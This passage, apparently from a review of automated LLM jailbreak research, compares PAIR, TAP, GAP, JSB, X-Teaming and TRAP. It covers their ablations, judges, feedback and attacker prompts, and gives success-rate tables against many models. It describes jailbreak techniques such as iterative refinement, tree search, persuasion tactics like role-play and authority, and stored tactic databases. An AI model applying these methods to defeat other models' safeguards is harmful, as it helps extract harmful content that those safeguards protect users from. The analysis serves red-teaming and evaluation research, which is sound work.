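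This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of refinement, because people had written the templates and already knew they worked on some models. PAIR may have gained from its revisions and lost as much by starting from weaker prompts. The comparison also used a simplified PAIR, whose attacker received only its latest prompt, the reply and a pass-or-fail verdict. A cleaner experiment would keep PAIR's attacker and instructions and change only whether the attacker sees the earlier replies.

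Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, came closer to separating the effects of the parts, though only for attacks carried out over a conversation with the target. They split five such attacks into interchangeable modules and fixed the number of turns and retries. The module that writes the next prompt accounted for most of the variation in success. Repairing failed prompts and the rules for when to retry or restart each brought moderate gains. Sampling repeatedly from one fixed strategy could also rival attacks that generate many different strategies.

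More rounds of PAIR don't seem to help much on a harder target either. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025) extended PAIR from 3 rounds to 15, with Mixtral attacking Llama-2-7B. PAIR found only two jailbreaks after the third round, 11% of its total. After a few refusals, the attacker tended to drift away from the original request. The paper's own method found 37% of its jailbreaks after the third round. It ranks prompts by how likely the target is to begin a compliant answer, so it can detect progress even when every reply is a refusal. The requests left for later rounds are harder for both methods, but the difference suggests that poor feedback also limits PAIR's later rounds.

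Outside jailbreaking, refining a prompt can clearly work better than making repeated independent attempts. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), an AI agent attempted computer security puzzles and rewrote its starting prompt after each failure. It solved more puzzles than it did with the same number of independent attempts, though each revision required one extra model call. A failed attempt at a puzzle probably gives the agent more clues, such as error messages or partial results, than a flat refusal gives a jailbreak attacker.

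## Branching and pruning

Unlike PAIR, TAP writes several revisions from the same point (branching) and discards some of them (pruning). Mehrotra and colleagues tested each change by attacking GPT-4 Turbo with 50 requests and switching off one feature at a time. Full TAP succeeded on 84% of the requests, compared with 72% without off-topic pruning and 48% without branching. PAIR, which has neither feature, succeeded on 44% of the same requests with the same attacker model and judge, so it can roughly stand in for the missing test with both features off. The table also gives the average number of queries per request, including failures.

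| | Without off-topic pruning | With off-topic pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Without branching | 44% (47.1 queries), PAIR | 48% (33.1 queries) |
| With branching | 72% (55.4 queries) | 84% (22.5 queries), full TAP |

Branching adds 28 points without off-topic pruning and 36 points with it, so its main effect (the average of the two) is 32 points. Off-topic pruning adds 4 points without branching and 12 with it, so its main effect is 8 points. On these figures, branching accounts for 70% of TAP's 40-point lead over PAIR if it is added before pruning, and 90% if it is added after.

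Fifty requests are enough to establish the effect of branching but not of off-topic pruning. The 36-point difference for branching has a standard error of about 9 points, so it is about four standard errors from zero. The 12-point difference for pruning has a standard error of about 8 points and could easily be due to chance. The 8-point interaction between the two is even less certain, with a standard error of 13 points.

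All versions faced the same requests, so comparing them request by request would be more precise. Mehrotra and colleagues report only totals, but these limit the possible results of such a comparison. In the case least favourable to branching, full TAP would have succeeded alone on 26 requests and the unbranched version alone on eight. Two equally good attacks would produce a split that lopsided only about three times in 1,000. In the case most favourable to off-topic pruning, full TAP would have succeeded alone on six requests and the version without that pruning on none. Equally good attacks would produce a split that lopsided about once in 32 tests.

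The percentages also depend on GPT-4 as the judge. Hand labeling found a smaller lead of 18 points, but it did not cover the two intermediate versions, so it is unclear how much of that lead comes from branching and how much from pruning.

### The version without branching

Repeating the unbranched version 40 times per request nominally gave it as large a query budget as full TAP, but the off-topic filter probably prevented it from using all of that budget. An unbranched chain has only one prompt per round, so if the filter deletes that prompt, nothing is left to revise and the chain ends. This is an inference from the algorithm, as the paper doesn't discuss this case.

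The query counts support this. The unbranched version failed on 52% of requests and must have gone through all 40 chains on each of them. Even if the successful requests had used no queries, an average of 33.1 queries over all requests leaves at most 64 for each failed request, or 1.6 per chain out of a possible ten.

The unbranched version therefore did very little refining and was close to best-of-N sampling with a filter. Its 48% success rate is a poor estimate of what a long chain of revisions could achieve. A fairer version would ask the attacker to rewrite an off-topic prompt instead of ending the chain.

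Branching makes a search less likely to end early because the filter removed an off-topic prompt. Suppose half of the attacker's prompts are off topic, independently of each other. A single chain then has a 50% chance of ending before its first query, a one in eight chance of sending a third prompt, and about a one in 1,000 chance of sending a tenth. With four branches, the chance that the filter removes every prompt in the first round is one in 16. Some of the 36 points may come from this effect rather than from exploring more ideas.

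The comparison without the filter, 72% against 44%, avoids this problem, but the branched version could send up to 340 queries per request and PAIR only 60. Suppose PAIR's success rate grew with its budget according to the power law that Hughes and colleagues found for best-of-N attacks, with an exponent of 0.3. Raising its cap to 340 queries would then lift its success rate from 44% to about 61%, closing more than half of the 28-point gap. PAIR isn't a best-of-N attack, so this is only a guess at how much the cap might matter.

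With a branching factor of 1, there is never more than one leaf, so pruning to the ten best-scoring prompts removes nothing. The effect of "branching" in the table therefore combines the effects of writing more revisions and selecting among them. The selection may not have contributed much. In another variant, the judge gave only a pass or a fail, so all failed prompts tied and the choice of which ten to keep was arbitrary. That variant succeeded on 86% of requests with an average of 23.4 queries, about the same as full TAP.

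### The version without off-topic pruning

The second variant, TAP-No-Prune, is slightly misnamed, since it still kept only the ten best-scoring prompts after each round. Some such limit is unavoidable, because a tree with four branches at every leaf and no pruning would have more than a million leaves by the tenth round.

The ten-prompt limit explains how removing the off-topic filter could lower the success rate even though the variant without it sent more than twice as many queries. If off-topic prompts fill the ten places, the program deletes the on-topic ones. This can happen easily because the judge gives the lowest score to both refusals and irrelevant answers, and the program breaks ties arbitrarily. An on-topic prompt that drew a refusal therefore has no advantage over an off-topic one. The 12-point drop, if real, may come from off-topic prompts displacing on-topic ones in a narrow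 tree. A search without a width limit might not show the same drop.

The unpruned version's reported average of 55.4 queries per request doesn't fit its published description. With no filter, a failed run should use all 340 queries, and 28% of requests failed, so the failures alone would bring the average to 95. Some failed runs must therefore have ended early. The attacker model may have failed to produce usable output in some rounds, though the paper gives no explanation. Whatever the cause, this version probably had fewer attempts than its settings suggest.

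The saving in queries is clearer than the gain in success. Off-topic pruning cut the average from 55.4 to 22.5, a reduction of 59%. That matters if the target limits or monitors queries, but it isn't a saving in total computation of the same size. Without the filter, every prompt costs one call each to the attacker, the target and the judge. With it, every prompt costs a call to the attacker and a topic check, and only the on-topic ones go on to the target and the judge. If a share f of prompts is off topic, the number of model calls per prompt changes from 3 to

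2 + 2(1 − f).

The filter therefore reduces the total number of calls only if more than half of the prompts are off topic. Mehrotra and colleagues found that most were, so the total probably fell, but by much less than 59%.

### Redundant openings and off-topic drift

Mehrotra and colleagues trace PAIR's weakness partly to its streams' shared starting point, which led to many first prompts with nearly identical strategies. TAP generates only four prompts from any one history. By the second round it has up to four histories, each with its own failed prompt and reply, and these differences tend to lead to different prompts. The paper does not measure how much PAIR's first prompts overlapped. If this explanation is right, though, it is another reason to distrust the unbranched version, which started up to 40 times from the same empty history.

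Both algorithms gave the attacker the same instructions, so the instructions can't explain the gap. TAP still had an 82% success rate on GPT-4 Turbo with a simpler prompt that left out the detailed examples.

The PAIR and TAP papers report different values for top-p, a sampling setting that restricts the model to the most likely next words until their probabilities add up to p. Chao and colleagues set it to 0.9 for PAIR's attacker, but TAP's appendix lists 0.1. A value that low would make the attacker nearly deterministic, so TAP's four branches from one history would be almost identical. If TAP's experiments used 0.1 for both methods, it would hurt PAIR more, because PAIR relies on random sampling to make its streams differ. The 0.1 may well be a misprint. When Mehrotra and colleagues reran PAIR, it succeeded on 60% of requests against GPT-4 and 56% against GPT-3.5, close to the original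 62% and 60%, so the baseline doesn't appear to have been weakened.

The attacker's other problem was drift, meaning that its prompts stopped asking for the requested information. Mehrotra and colleagues found that a prompt was up to 50% more likely to be off topic if the one before it had been, even though the attacker could have learned from the earlier prompt's low score. They conclude that off-topic prompts in the history encourage more of them, which would make early filtering valuable.

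This pattern could also arise without any such influence, because some requests may be harder for the attacker to stay on topic for. Suppose half of the requests produce off-topic prompts 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, whatever the history contains. The next prompt would then be off-topic 68% of the time after an off-topic prompt and 32% of the time after an on-topic one. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by deleting the off-topic prompt from the history in half of the runs, while keeping the request and the stage of the search the same.

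### PAIR and TAP on other targets

Mehrotra and colleagues ran both algorithms against nine targets, again with 50 requests and Vicuna as the attacker. The table shows success rates judged by GPT-4 and by hand, and the average number of queries.

| Target | GPT-4 judge: TAP | GPT-4 judge: PAIR | By hand: TAP | By hand: PAIR | Queries: TAP | Queries: PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 94% | 84% | 82% | 11.8 | 14.7 |
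| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 66.4 | 60.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% | 56% | 80% | 68% | 23.1 | 37.7 |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 60% | 74% | 60% | 28.8 | 39.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 44% | 76% | 58% | 22.5 | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 78% | 88% | 62% | 16.2 | 40.3 |
| PaLM-2 | 98% | 86% | 70% | 62% | 16.2 | 27.6 |
| Gemini Pro | 96% | 81% | 76% | 62% | 12.4 | 11.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 24% | 42% | 22% | 116.2 | 55.0 |

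TAP did better on every target by both measures. Its average lead was 20 points with GPT-4 as the judge and 13 points with manual judging. Under the GPT-4 judge, TAP's lead was largest on GPT-4 Turbo, the only target in the ablation, so the ablation probably overstates how much the tree helps on a typical target.

TAP also outperformed PAIR on 123 new requests, which Mehrotra and colleagues generated after finishing the other experiments so that the requests could not have influenced TAP's settings. Against GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded on 85% of them and PAIR on 52%, a difference of about six standard errors. The new requests were variations on the old ones, so this tests for overfitting to particular requests more than it tests whether the lead extends to other kinds of harm.

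TAP jailbroke Llama-2 on only two requests, and PAIR on none. Jailbreaks for this model do exist, since GCG found them for 54% of the requests using the model's weights. But branching only produces more of the kinds of prompts that the attacker can already write, which helps little if almost none of them has any chance of working. Pruning by score doesn't help either, because flat refusals all get the same score.

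The comparison between TAP and PAIR is least reliable on Claude 3 Opus, where TAP used more than twice as many queries and PAIR's result varied widely. When Mehrotra and colleagues put Llama Guard in front of the same model to replace unsafe replies with refusals, PAIR's success rate rose from 24% to 48%, while TAP's fell from 60% to 44%. An added filter should not make a model easier to jailbreak, so PAIR's increase suggests that something besides the filter differed between the two experiments.

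Other teams have found smaller differences. *HarmBench* (2024), a standard set of requests and attacks, includes both algorithms and 29 target models. TAP succeeded on 45.2% of requests on average and PAIR on 40.7%. The gap on GPT-4 Turbo was 3.4 points, compared with the 40 points that Mehrotra and colleagues found. The differences are smaller partly because some requests ask for copyrighted text, and both attacks usually fail on those. On the standard harmful requests alone, TAP's lead was 7.8 points on average but only 2.7 on GPT-4 Turbo.

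In *HarmBench*, TAP outperformed PAIR on 21 of the 29 models. On the six most resistant models, three versions of Llama-2 and three of Claude, neither attack exceeded a 15% success rate, and PAIR did at least as well as TAP on all six. This fits the Llama-2 result above. The tree seems to help when the attacker's prompts work some of the time, and to add little when they almost never do.

*AutoRedTeamer* (2025) later tested these two attacks on a newer open model, Llama-3.1-70B, as baselines for its own attack. Both succeeded on 60% of requests.

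TAP leads again when both attacks have very few queries. In *Diagnose Before You Refine*, Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave both algorithms the same attacker model, Mixtral, and counted only the first ten queries per request. Judges separate from those guiding the attacks scored the replies to 100 requests.

| Target | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|
| Five open models, average | 58.8% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 39% | 67% |
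| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 22% | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 15% |

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of branching, even though both methods get the same number of queries. PAIR ran with 30 parallel streams, so its first ten queries may all have been first prompts, written before the attacker had seen any reply. TAP writes only four first prompts, so it is sending revisions by its fifth query at the latest. The comparison may therefore show the value of one round of feedback. TAP has a second advantage because it filters out off-topic prompts before sending them, while in PAIR they count toward the ten queries.

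The comparison between TAP and PAIR depends on the measure too. TAP got more replies past the threshold for success, but its replies were not much more useful on average. Tan and colleagues also scored replies with StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how useful a reply would be for the harmful purpose. On the five open models, the average was 0.725 for TAP and 0.716 for PAIR. On Claude Haiku 5.5, PAIR scored slightly higher.

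*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) matched the budgets more carefully in its tests of many attacker and target pairs. It shrank TAP's tree to 7 prompts in the first round and 6 in each of the next three, so that TAP and PAIR each had 25 attempts.

### Sharing what each branch has found

Each branch in TAP keeps its own history, so a framing that draws a partial answer in one branch doesn't help the others. *Graph of Attacks with Pruning* (Schwartz, Bespalov and colleagues, 2025) introduces GAP, which keeps TAP's two kinds of pruning but stores the highest-scoring attempts from all branches in a shared memory. The attacker receives the best of these attempts whenever it writes a new prompt. With a branching factor of 5, a width of 3 and a depth of 5, GAP can send at most 65 queries per request.

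The GAP paper's main result, a 20.8% increase in success over TAP, reflects both the new search and a stronger attacker model, because GAP used Mistral-123B as the attacker and TAP used Vicuna-13B. The 20.8% is also an average of relative improvements, which makes it larger than the 16-point difference between the average success rates. Schwartz and colleagues also ran GAP with Vicuna, which allows a comparison of the two search methods with the same attacker model.

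| Target | TAP, Vicuna | GAP, Vicuna | GAP, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78% (26.3 queries) | 92% (14.2) | 96% (10.4) |
| Gemma-9B | 74% (14.5 queries) | 96% (6.7) | 100% (4.2) |
| Qwen-7B | 96% (16.4 queries) | 96% (11.6) | 100% (6.7) |
| Average | 82.7% (19.1 queries) | 94.7% (10.8) | 98.7% (7.1) |

With the same attacker, GAP leads TAP by 12 points, and replacing Vicuna with Mistral adds 4 more. Even with only 50 requests per target, the 22-point difference on Gemma is well outside sampling error, but the 14-point difference on GPT-3.5 is borderline, and there is no difference on Qwen. All three targets are fairly easy to jailbreak, so the larger attacker has little room to do better. When the team adapted the attacks to put the request into an image and tested them on GPT-4o, GAP reached 46% with Vicuna and 44% with Mistral, and TAP reached 40%. These differences could all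 be due to chance.

The 12-point gain is hard to interpret because GAP's memory also carries over from one request to the next. TAP starts every request from nothing, while GAP's attacker can reuse what worked on earlier requests and may have dozens of successes to draw on by the last of the 50. The gain could come from sharing between branches, between requests, or both. Schwartz and colleagues report no version that clears the memory after each request, which would separate the two effects.

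Sharing between requests also affects how to interpret the success rate, because queries spent on early requests contribute to success on later ones. The result for a request therefore depends on its place in the order. The average of 10.8 queries applies to a long campaign of similar attacks, and a single new request would probably take more.

Sharing successful examples could also hurt the search, because an attacker that always receives the same ones may keep writing variations on them. The results on these three targets show no sign of this, but sharing might still hurt on requests that need an unusual approach. Other designs apply the tree to tactics instead of prompts. In *TRAP* (2026), a hierarchy of 36 tactics worked at least as well as a flat list on five of the six targets that the attack could break.

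*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026), from the security company Dreadnode, compares TAP and GAP on a more recent target, Meta's Llama 4 Scout. It also includes Crescendo, an attack that begins a conversation harmlessly and escalates step by step. An AI agent chose and ran the attacks, using 68 harmful or discriminatory requests. TAP succeeded on 96% of the requests, with an average of 25.4 trials per request. GAP and Crescendo both succeeded on 100%, with averages of 8.6 and 9.4 trials.

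GAP needed fewer trials than TAP, similar to the result in the original paper, but this was a product demonstration rather than a controlled comparison. The agent combined the attacks with several ways of disguising a request, and one model, Kimi K2, served as both attacker and judge. Success rates were so close to 100% that only the number of trials can distinguish the attacks. Crescendo, which uses a single escalating conversation, needed about as few trials as GAP, which suggests that a tree wasn't necessary against this target.

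The scoring was also generous. Dheekonda and colleagues report an overall success rate of 85% across 674 attacks, which matches the 573 attacks that produced a "finding" of any severity. Their system classed only 401 attacks (59.5%) as full jailbreaks and another 20 as partial ones, so the other 152 findings appear to come from replies that it had classed as refusals. The rates for the individual attack algorithms can't be on the same basis as the overall figure, because 96%, 100% and 100% don't average to 85%. For these rates, Dheekonda and colleagues probably counted a request as broken if any version of the attack succeeded on it, which gives each algorithm several chances per request.

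## The judge and the feedback it gives

The judge in an iterative jailbreak algorithm can stop the search when an attempt succeeds, rank prompts so that the program keeps the highest-ranked ones, and give the attacker feedback on what to change. PAIR's judge stops the search and gives feedback, while TAP's does all three.

Only feedback could directly make the attacker better at writing prompts. Stopping and ranking act on prompts that already exist, so there a more accurate judge can only end the search at the right moment or pick out the best prompt. In a tree search, ranking also indirectly affects later prompts, because the attacker builds on the ones the program kept.

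### Stopping too early

If the judge labels a failed reply as a jailbreak, the search ends with a prompt that doesn't work. Suppose each prompt has a 5% chance of working, and the judge detects every real success. If the judge also labels 1% of failures as jailbreaks, the search ends on a real jailbreak 84% of the time. If it mislabels 20% of failures, that rate falls to 21%.

Mehrotra and colleagues tested TAP with three cheaper evaluators in place of GPT-4. The table shows success rates, with the average number of queries in brackets. GPT-4 made the final decision on success in every case.

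| Evaluator during the search | Vicuna-13B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98% (11.8) | 76% (23.1) | 84% (22.5) |
| Llama Guard | 62% (47.4) | 27% (72.2) | 26% (78.7) |
| Refusal-phrase rule | 24% (5.2) | 8% (5.0) | 4% (5.6) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14% (4.7) | 4% (4.9) | 4% (4.4) |

With GPT-3.5 Turbo or the refusal-phrase rule as the judge, the average search ended after about five queries, barely more than the four prompts of TAP's first round. Mehrotra and colleagues attribute the low success rates to false successes that stopped the search. We can therefore learn almost nothing about ranking or feedback from these two tests, because the searches ended before either could affect the results.

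Llama Guard's result is harder to explain. Its version of TAP had no off-topic filter, but TAP without that filter still reached 72% on GPT-4 Turbo when GPT-4 was the judge. False successes are probably the main reason here too. Llama Guard received only the target's reply, not the request, so it could count an unsafe answer to a different question as a success. The query counts fit this explanation. On GPT-4 Turbo, 74% of the searches failed, but the average search used 78.7 queries, so at most 23% can have used the full 340. At least half of all searches must therefore have failed before reaching that limit.

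Missing a real jailbreak does less damage than a false success, since the search continues and may find another. Chao and colleagues likewise prioritized avoiding false successes when they chose a judge for the 2024 revision of the PAIR paper. They compared six candidate judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 prompts and replies, about half of them jailbreaks.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Failures wrongly passed | Jailbreaks missed |
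|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| Llama-13B classifier from a 2023 competition | 81% | 11% | 30% |
| Refusal-phrase rule | 80% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 66% | 4% | 74% |

Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard, which had a low rate of false successes and is open, so others can reproduce the results. If it missed jailbreaks as often during the attacks as in the comparison, PAIR must often have kept searching after it had succeeded. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest, and it was small. With about 50 failed replies, the gap between GPT-4's false-success rate of 16% and Llama Guard's 7% is only four or five replies.

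Tan and colleagues measured the effect of the stopping threshold more directly, using JSB, the attack they introduced in *Diagnose Before You Refine*. JSB stops when its judge's score, from 0 to 1, reaches a set threshold. They recorded searches with a threshold of 0.9 and worked out where lower thresholds would have ended them. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 increased the average success rate on five open models from 83.2% to 90.6% and the average number of queries from 6.7 to 13.0. A threshold of 0.9 took an average of 22.3 queries and brought no further gain. Every threshold was applied to the same recorded searches, so the 7-point gain can't be due to better feedback.

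### Ranking the prompts

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov and colleagues tested how much the judge matters apart from deciding when to stop the search. They ran PAIR with two fixed attackers, Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B, and changed only the judge used during the search. Each request got five streams of five rounds. Afterwards, a separate judge from HarmBench scored all the replies.

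ASR@25 is the share of requests for which at least one of the 25 prompts worked. ASR@1 is the share for which the prompt that the search's own judge ranked highest worked. ASR@25 stayed nearly constant across judges, while ASR@1 rose with the judge's general ability.

Suppose three of the 25 prompts for a request work. ASR@25 counts the request as a success however the judge ranks them. A perfect judge would always put a working prompt first, while a judge that ranked at random would do so only 12% of the time. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that the judge affects which prompt is selected, not how good the prompts are. They argue that the search therefore doesn't need an expensive judge, because selection can wait until the end.

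This conclusion is well supported for PAIR with these two attackers, but the experiment varied only the accuracy of the scores. The attackers always received some feedback and could still read the target's replies. Both were also small models, which may not have been able to use a more accurate score.

The result may not carry over to tree search either, because PAIR never discards a prompt for a low score as TAP does.

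TAP's tests with cheaper evaluators don't settle this, because early stopping masked any effect of ranking. The pass-or-fail variant is more informative. It still used GPT-4 to decide when to stop and which prompts were off topic, but it didn't rank failed prompts, and it did about as well as full TAP. That suggests fine-grained scores are not essential even in a tree search. With only 50 requests, though, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the test could have missed a true loss of 10 points.

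The choice of judge seems to matter more in X-Teaming, an attack that holds a conversation with the target. X-Teaming normally revises each message until the judge scores the reply higher than any earlier one, then moves to the next turn. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) ran it against GPT-4o on 159 requests. With a four-level scoring scale, it succeeded on 51.6% of requests when GPT-4o was the judge, 59.8% with Gemini 3 Flash and 65.2% with GPT-5.4. The scoring instructions mattered even more, since the success rate with GPT-4o as the judge rose to 73.0% on a five-level scale. If each judge also decided whether its own attack had succeeded, some of these differences would come from what the judges counted as success.

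Gong and colleagues also misled the judge as a defence. They reworded the target's replies to look more harmful without changing their meaning, which cut X-Teaming's success rate from 73% to 17%. Some of this drop came from false successes that ended the attack early. When they let the attack continue after a top score, the success rate rose only to 31%. Making the replies look less harmful instead, which should not trigger false successes, cut the success rate to 35%.

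Misleading scores therefore harm X-Teaming even when they don't stop it early. They could move the conversation on at the wrong time or lead to bad advice for the attacker, and these tests don't separate the two effects. Gong and colleagues tested the rule for moving on by itself. They left the scores unchanged but let some turns pass without a higher score. Success fell as they allowed more such turns, so at least part of the judge's influence comes from controlling when the conversation moves on.

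### Telling the attacker what to change

A score adds little to what PAIR's attacker can already get from the target's reply. With Llama Guard as the judge, it adds almost nothing, because Llama Guard only classifies a reply as a successful jailbreak or a failure. A success ends the search, so the attacker only receives failure verdicts. PAIR still jailbroke Vicuna on 88% of requests with this judge.

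Feedback is more useful when it contains information that the target's reply doesn't. The attack in *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* ranks prompts using the target's word probabilities. One model then explains why the better prompts did better, and another uses the explanation to revise the attacker's instructions. As a check, the researchers gave the first model the prompts in reverse order. Its advice reversed too, and the attack's success rate fell. This is direct evidence that the content of the feedback matters, but it shows only that wrong advice does harm, not how much good advice adds compared with none.

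With Mixtral as the attacker and Llama-3-8B as the target, this method succeeded on 88% of requests, TAP on 76% and PAIR on 66%. With the weaker Vicuna as the attacker, the gap was much larger, with success rates of 64% for this method, 18% for TAP and 20% for PAIR. Good feedback may partly make up for a weak attacker. But besides its 240 queries per request, the method calculated the target's word probabilities 1,920 times, which requires access that PAIR and TAP don't need.

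JSB is designed to give more useful feedback using only black-box access. Its judge, a model called Jev, assesses whether a reply engages with the request and how relevant, specific and complete it is. The attacker receives a single score from 1 to 10 instead of these separate ratings, along with one sentence about the reply's main weakness, for example that it left parts out.

With ten queries per request and Mixtral as the attacker, JSB succeeded on 84.4% of requests on average across five open models, compared with 72.6% for TAP. On a second set of requests, JSB averaged 95.2% and TAP 87.0%. JSB also led on all three closed models. The lead on Claude Haiku 5.5 was small, at 19% against 15% with ten queries and 31% against 25% with 40. With 100 requests, a six-point difference is less than one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

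Tan and colleagues varied the query budget, the stopping threshold and the attacker model, but don't report testing JSB without the diagnostic feedback. The comparison with TAP can't isolate the feedback's effect, because JSB differs in several other ways. It adds an instruction to each round telling the attacker which tactic to use, and it switches tactics when progress stalls. A search thread that has tried every tactic restarts from the best attempt found by any thread. JSB uses PAIR's attacker system prompt unchanged, but the added instructions give its attacker more guidance than PAIR's or TAP's.

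Some of JSB's lead may also come from ranking. The final evaluators scored only the one prompt per request that each attack's own judge had selected. This is similar to ASR@1 in Panfilov and colleagues' experiment, which rose with better judges even though the attacker's prompts were no better. JSB selected its prompts with Jev, while PAIR and TAP used GPT-4o-mini. Jev seems to agree well with the HarmBench evaluator. When Tan and colleagues used it to filter one target's replies, it blocked 54 of PAIR's 57 successes and 72 of TAP's 76. Scoring all ten replies from each attack would show how much of the 12-point lead remains without any advantage from ranking.

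JSB also depended less on the attacker model. When Vicuna replaced Mixtral in attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, JSB's success rate fell from 86% to 78%, while TAP's fell from 76% to 32% and PAIR's from 57% to 37%. The diagnostic sentence, the instructions on tactics, or both may have helped Vicuna. Testing a version of JSB that kept the tactics but replaced the diagnosis with a generic request to improve could separate their effects.

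Outside jailbreaking, written feedback has had mixed results. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) tested whether models could improve their answers using a judge's critiques, and none of the judges produced a net benefit. Some praised wrong answers for being easy to follow, and some criticized correct ones over minor style issues.

Diagnosis was more useful in *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), where models repaired faulty code. All of them received a verdict on whether the code was correct. In 10 of 12 settings, adding a written diagnosis worked better than adding a program that generates an input to expose the fault. The advantage was 3 to 7 points on hard problems. The program was often missing, so much of this comparison was between a diagnosis and the verdict alone. Of the 163 diagnoses that correctly identified a bug, 134 pointed to particular code, which is far more precise than telling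 a jailbreak attacker that an answer was incomplete.

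## What the attacker's instructions contribute

PAIR and TAP give their attacker model the same instructions, so comparing the two algorithms can't show how much the instructions matter. Other experiments keep the search roughly fixed and change the text that the attacker receives, by removing parts of its system prompt or by adding tactics, past successes or an invented identity.

### What an attacker system prompt contains

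TAP and JSB both reuse PAIR's attacker system prompt, so it is a good guide to what attacker prompts contain. It includes the request, a persuasion tactic, a description of how the judge scores replies, and worked examples with reasons they might succeed. It also sets the two-part output format with its self-assessment.

PAIR uses three versions of this prompt in different streams, built around logical appeal, endorsement by an authority, and role-play. With the chatbot that must not reveal the ending of a detective novel, the attacker might argue that a librarian needs the ending to catalogue the book (logical appeal), cite the publisher's permission (authority), or ask for a scene in which two readers discuss the culprit (role-play).

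The task description and the output format are hard to test because the loop can't run without them. Tactics and examples can help from the first prompt, but the self-assessment can help only from the second, since the attacker has nothing to assess before then.

### Removing parts of PAIR's prompt

Chao and colleagues used Mixtral to attack Vicuna on 100 requests, removing the worked examples in one test and the self-assessment in another. The last column of the table also includes queries from failed requests, assuming each used all 90 allowed.

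| Attacker system prompt | Success rate | Queries per success | Queries per jailbreak, including failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 93% | 13.0 | 20 |
| Without worked examples | 76% | 14.0 | 42 |
| Without self-assessment | 87% | 14.7 | 28 |

Removing the examples lowered the success rate by 17 points and roughly doubled the number of queries per jailbreak. The drop is about three and a half standard errors, so it is probably real, but its size is less certain. The same full version appears to have reached 88% in the paper's main results, and the drop from that figure is 12 points, or a little over two standard errors.

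Removing the self-assessment lowered the success rate by six points compared with the 93% run but by only one point compared with the 88% run. The drop is about the size of the variation between runs, so it is too small to interpret. Chao and colleagues take the drop as a sign that reasoning before writing improves the attacker's search. They may be right, but PAIR's streams are only three rounds long and most successes came in the first two, which leaves little for the self-assessment to improve. Longer streams and a harder target would test their explanation better.

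Which model diagnoses a failed attack may also matter. In PAIR, the attacker both diagnoses the failure and writes the next prompt. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026) separated these tasks in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, and their results favour letting the target's own session diagnose the failure while a separate attacker writes the new prompt.

The worked examples seem to have mattered less in TAP, which lost only two points on GPT-4 Turbo with a simpler prompt that omitted them. Branching may make up for weaker first prompts, but the test used only 50 requests and could also have missed a 10-point loss. The attacker and target models were different too.

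Chao and colleagues noticed that PAIR's prompts became more direct and less creative without the examples. They did not test removing both the examples and the tactics, so the ablation does not measure what the instructions contribute as a whole.

Better instructions can also help without iterative search. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, had GPT-4o write 384 attacks and sent each one 50 times to a target that also ran on GPT-4o. They then selected pairs of attacks with similar meanings but very different success rates. A model used these pairs to write ten possible additions to the attacker's instructions, and the team kept the best one. Attacks written with this addition succeeded more often on average. Some of that gain may be luck, because the best of ten candidates usually looks better than it is. However,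 the additions helped less when the model had learned from pairs of attacks that had each been tried only once. Picking the best of ten would have inflated both results, so the content of the instructions probably mattered.

### How much the tactics overlap

When Chao and colleagues evaluated PAIR's three tactics separately, role-play produced 82 of the 88 jailbreaks for Vicuna. The other two, logical appeal and authority endorsement, were therefore needed for at most six requests.

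The other two tactics may still have broken most of the same 82 requests, which would make the three largely interchangeable on this target, or they may have broken only a few, which would make role-play stronger. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing which requests each tactic broke, since the totals don't show the overlap.

Overlap on Vicuna is also weak evidence about harder targets. Vicuna is so easy to jailbreak that several tactics can work on the same request, while a model trained to resist role-play might be vulnerable only to a different tactic. PAIR succeeded too rarely on the most resistant models it attacked for us to compare tactics there. It broke Llama-2 on four requests and the two Claude models on three in total.

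*TRAP* suggests that the best tactic varies between targets. It ranked eight families of tactics on six models. Hiding the request in disguised text was the most successful family on DeepSeek-V3.2 and the least successful on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Instruction overrides and personas ranked second on GPT-4o mini but last on two other models. TRAP chose its tactics adaptively, so some families got more attempts than others and the exact ranks are uncertain. An attacker who doesn't know the target's weak points still has a reason to use several tactics, even if one would have been enough for Vicuna.

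### Stored tactics and past successes

TRAP keeps most of its tactical knowledge outside the attacker's instructions. A program picks a tactic from a strategy database, a stored list of described tactics, and fills in a matching template for the request. It can also blend in wording from a stored prompt that worked before. The attacker model, Qwen2.5-7B, helps with the writing when progress stalls or no stored prompt is useful. After each attempt, the program adjusts its preference for the tactic according to the judge's score and carries these preferences over to the next request. Google DeepMind has also experimented with a strategy database.

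The full database holds 164 tactics in a hierarchy from broad families to specific techniques. The hierarchy lets the program apply what it learns about one tactic to related ones. If one kind of role-play succeeds, the program becomes more likely to try the others. With a flat list, it has to learn about each tactic separately.

The TRAP team tested the same 36 tactics arranged as a hierarchy and as a flat list. They also tested the full database with and without stored examples. Each version had up to ten queries for each of 52 requests.

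| Target | 36 tactics, flat list | 36 tactics, hierarchy | 164 tactics, no stored examples | 164 tactics, stored examples |
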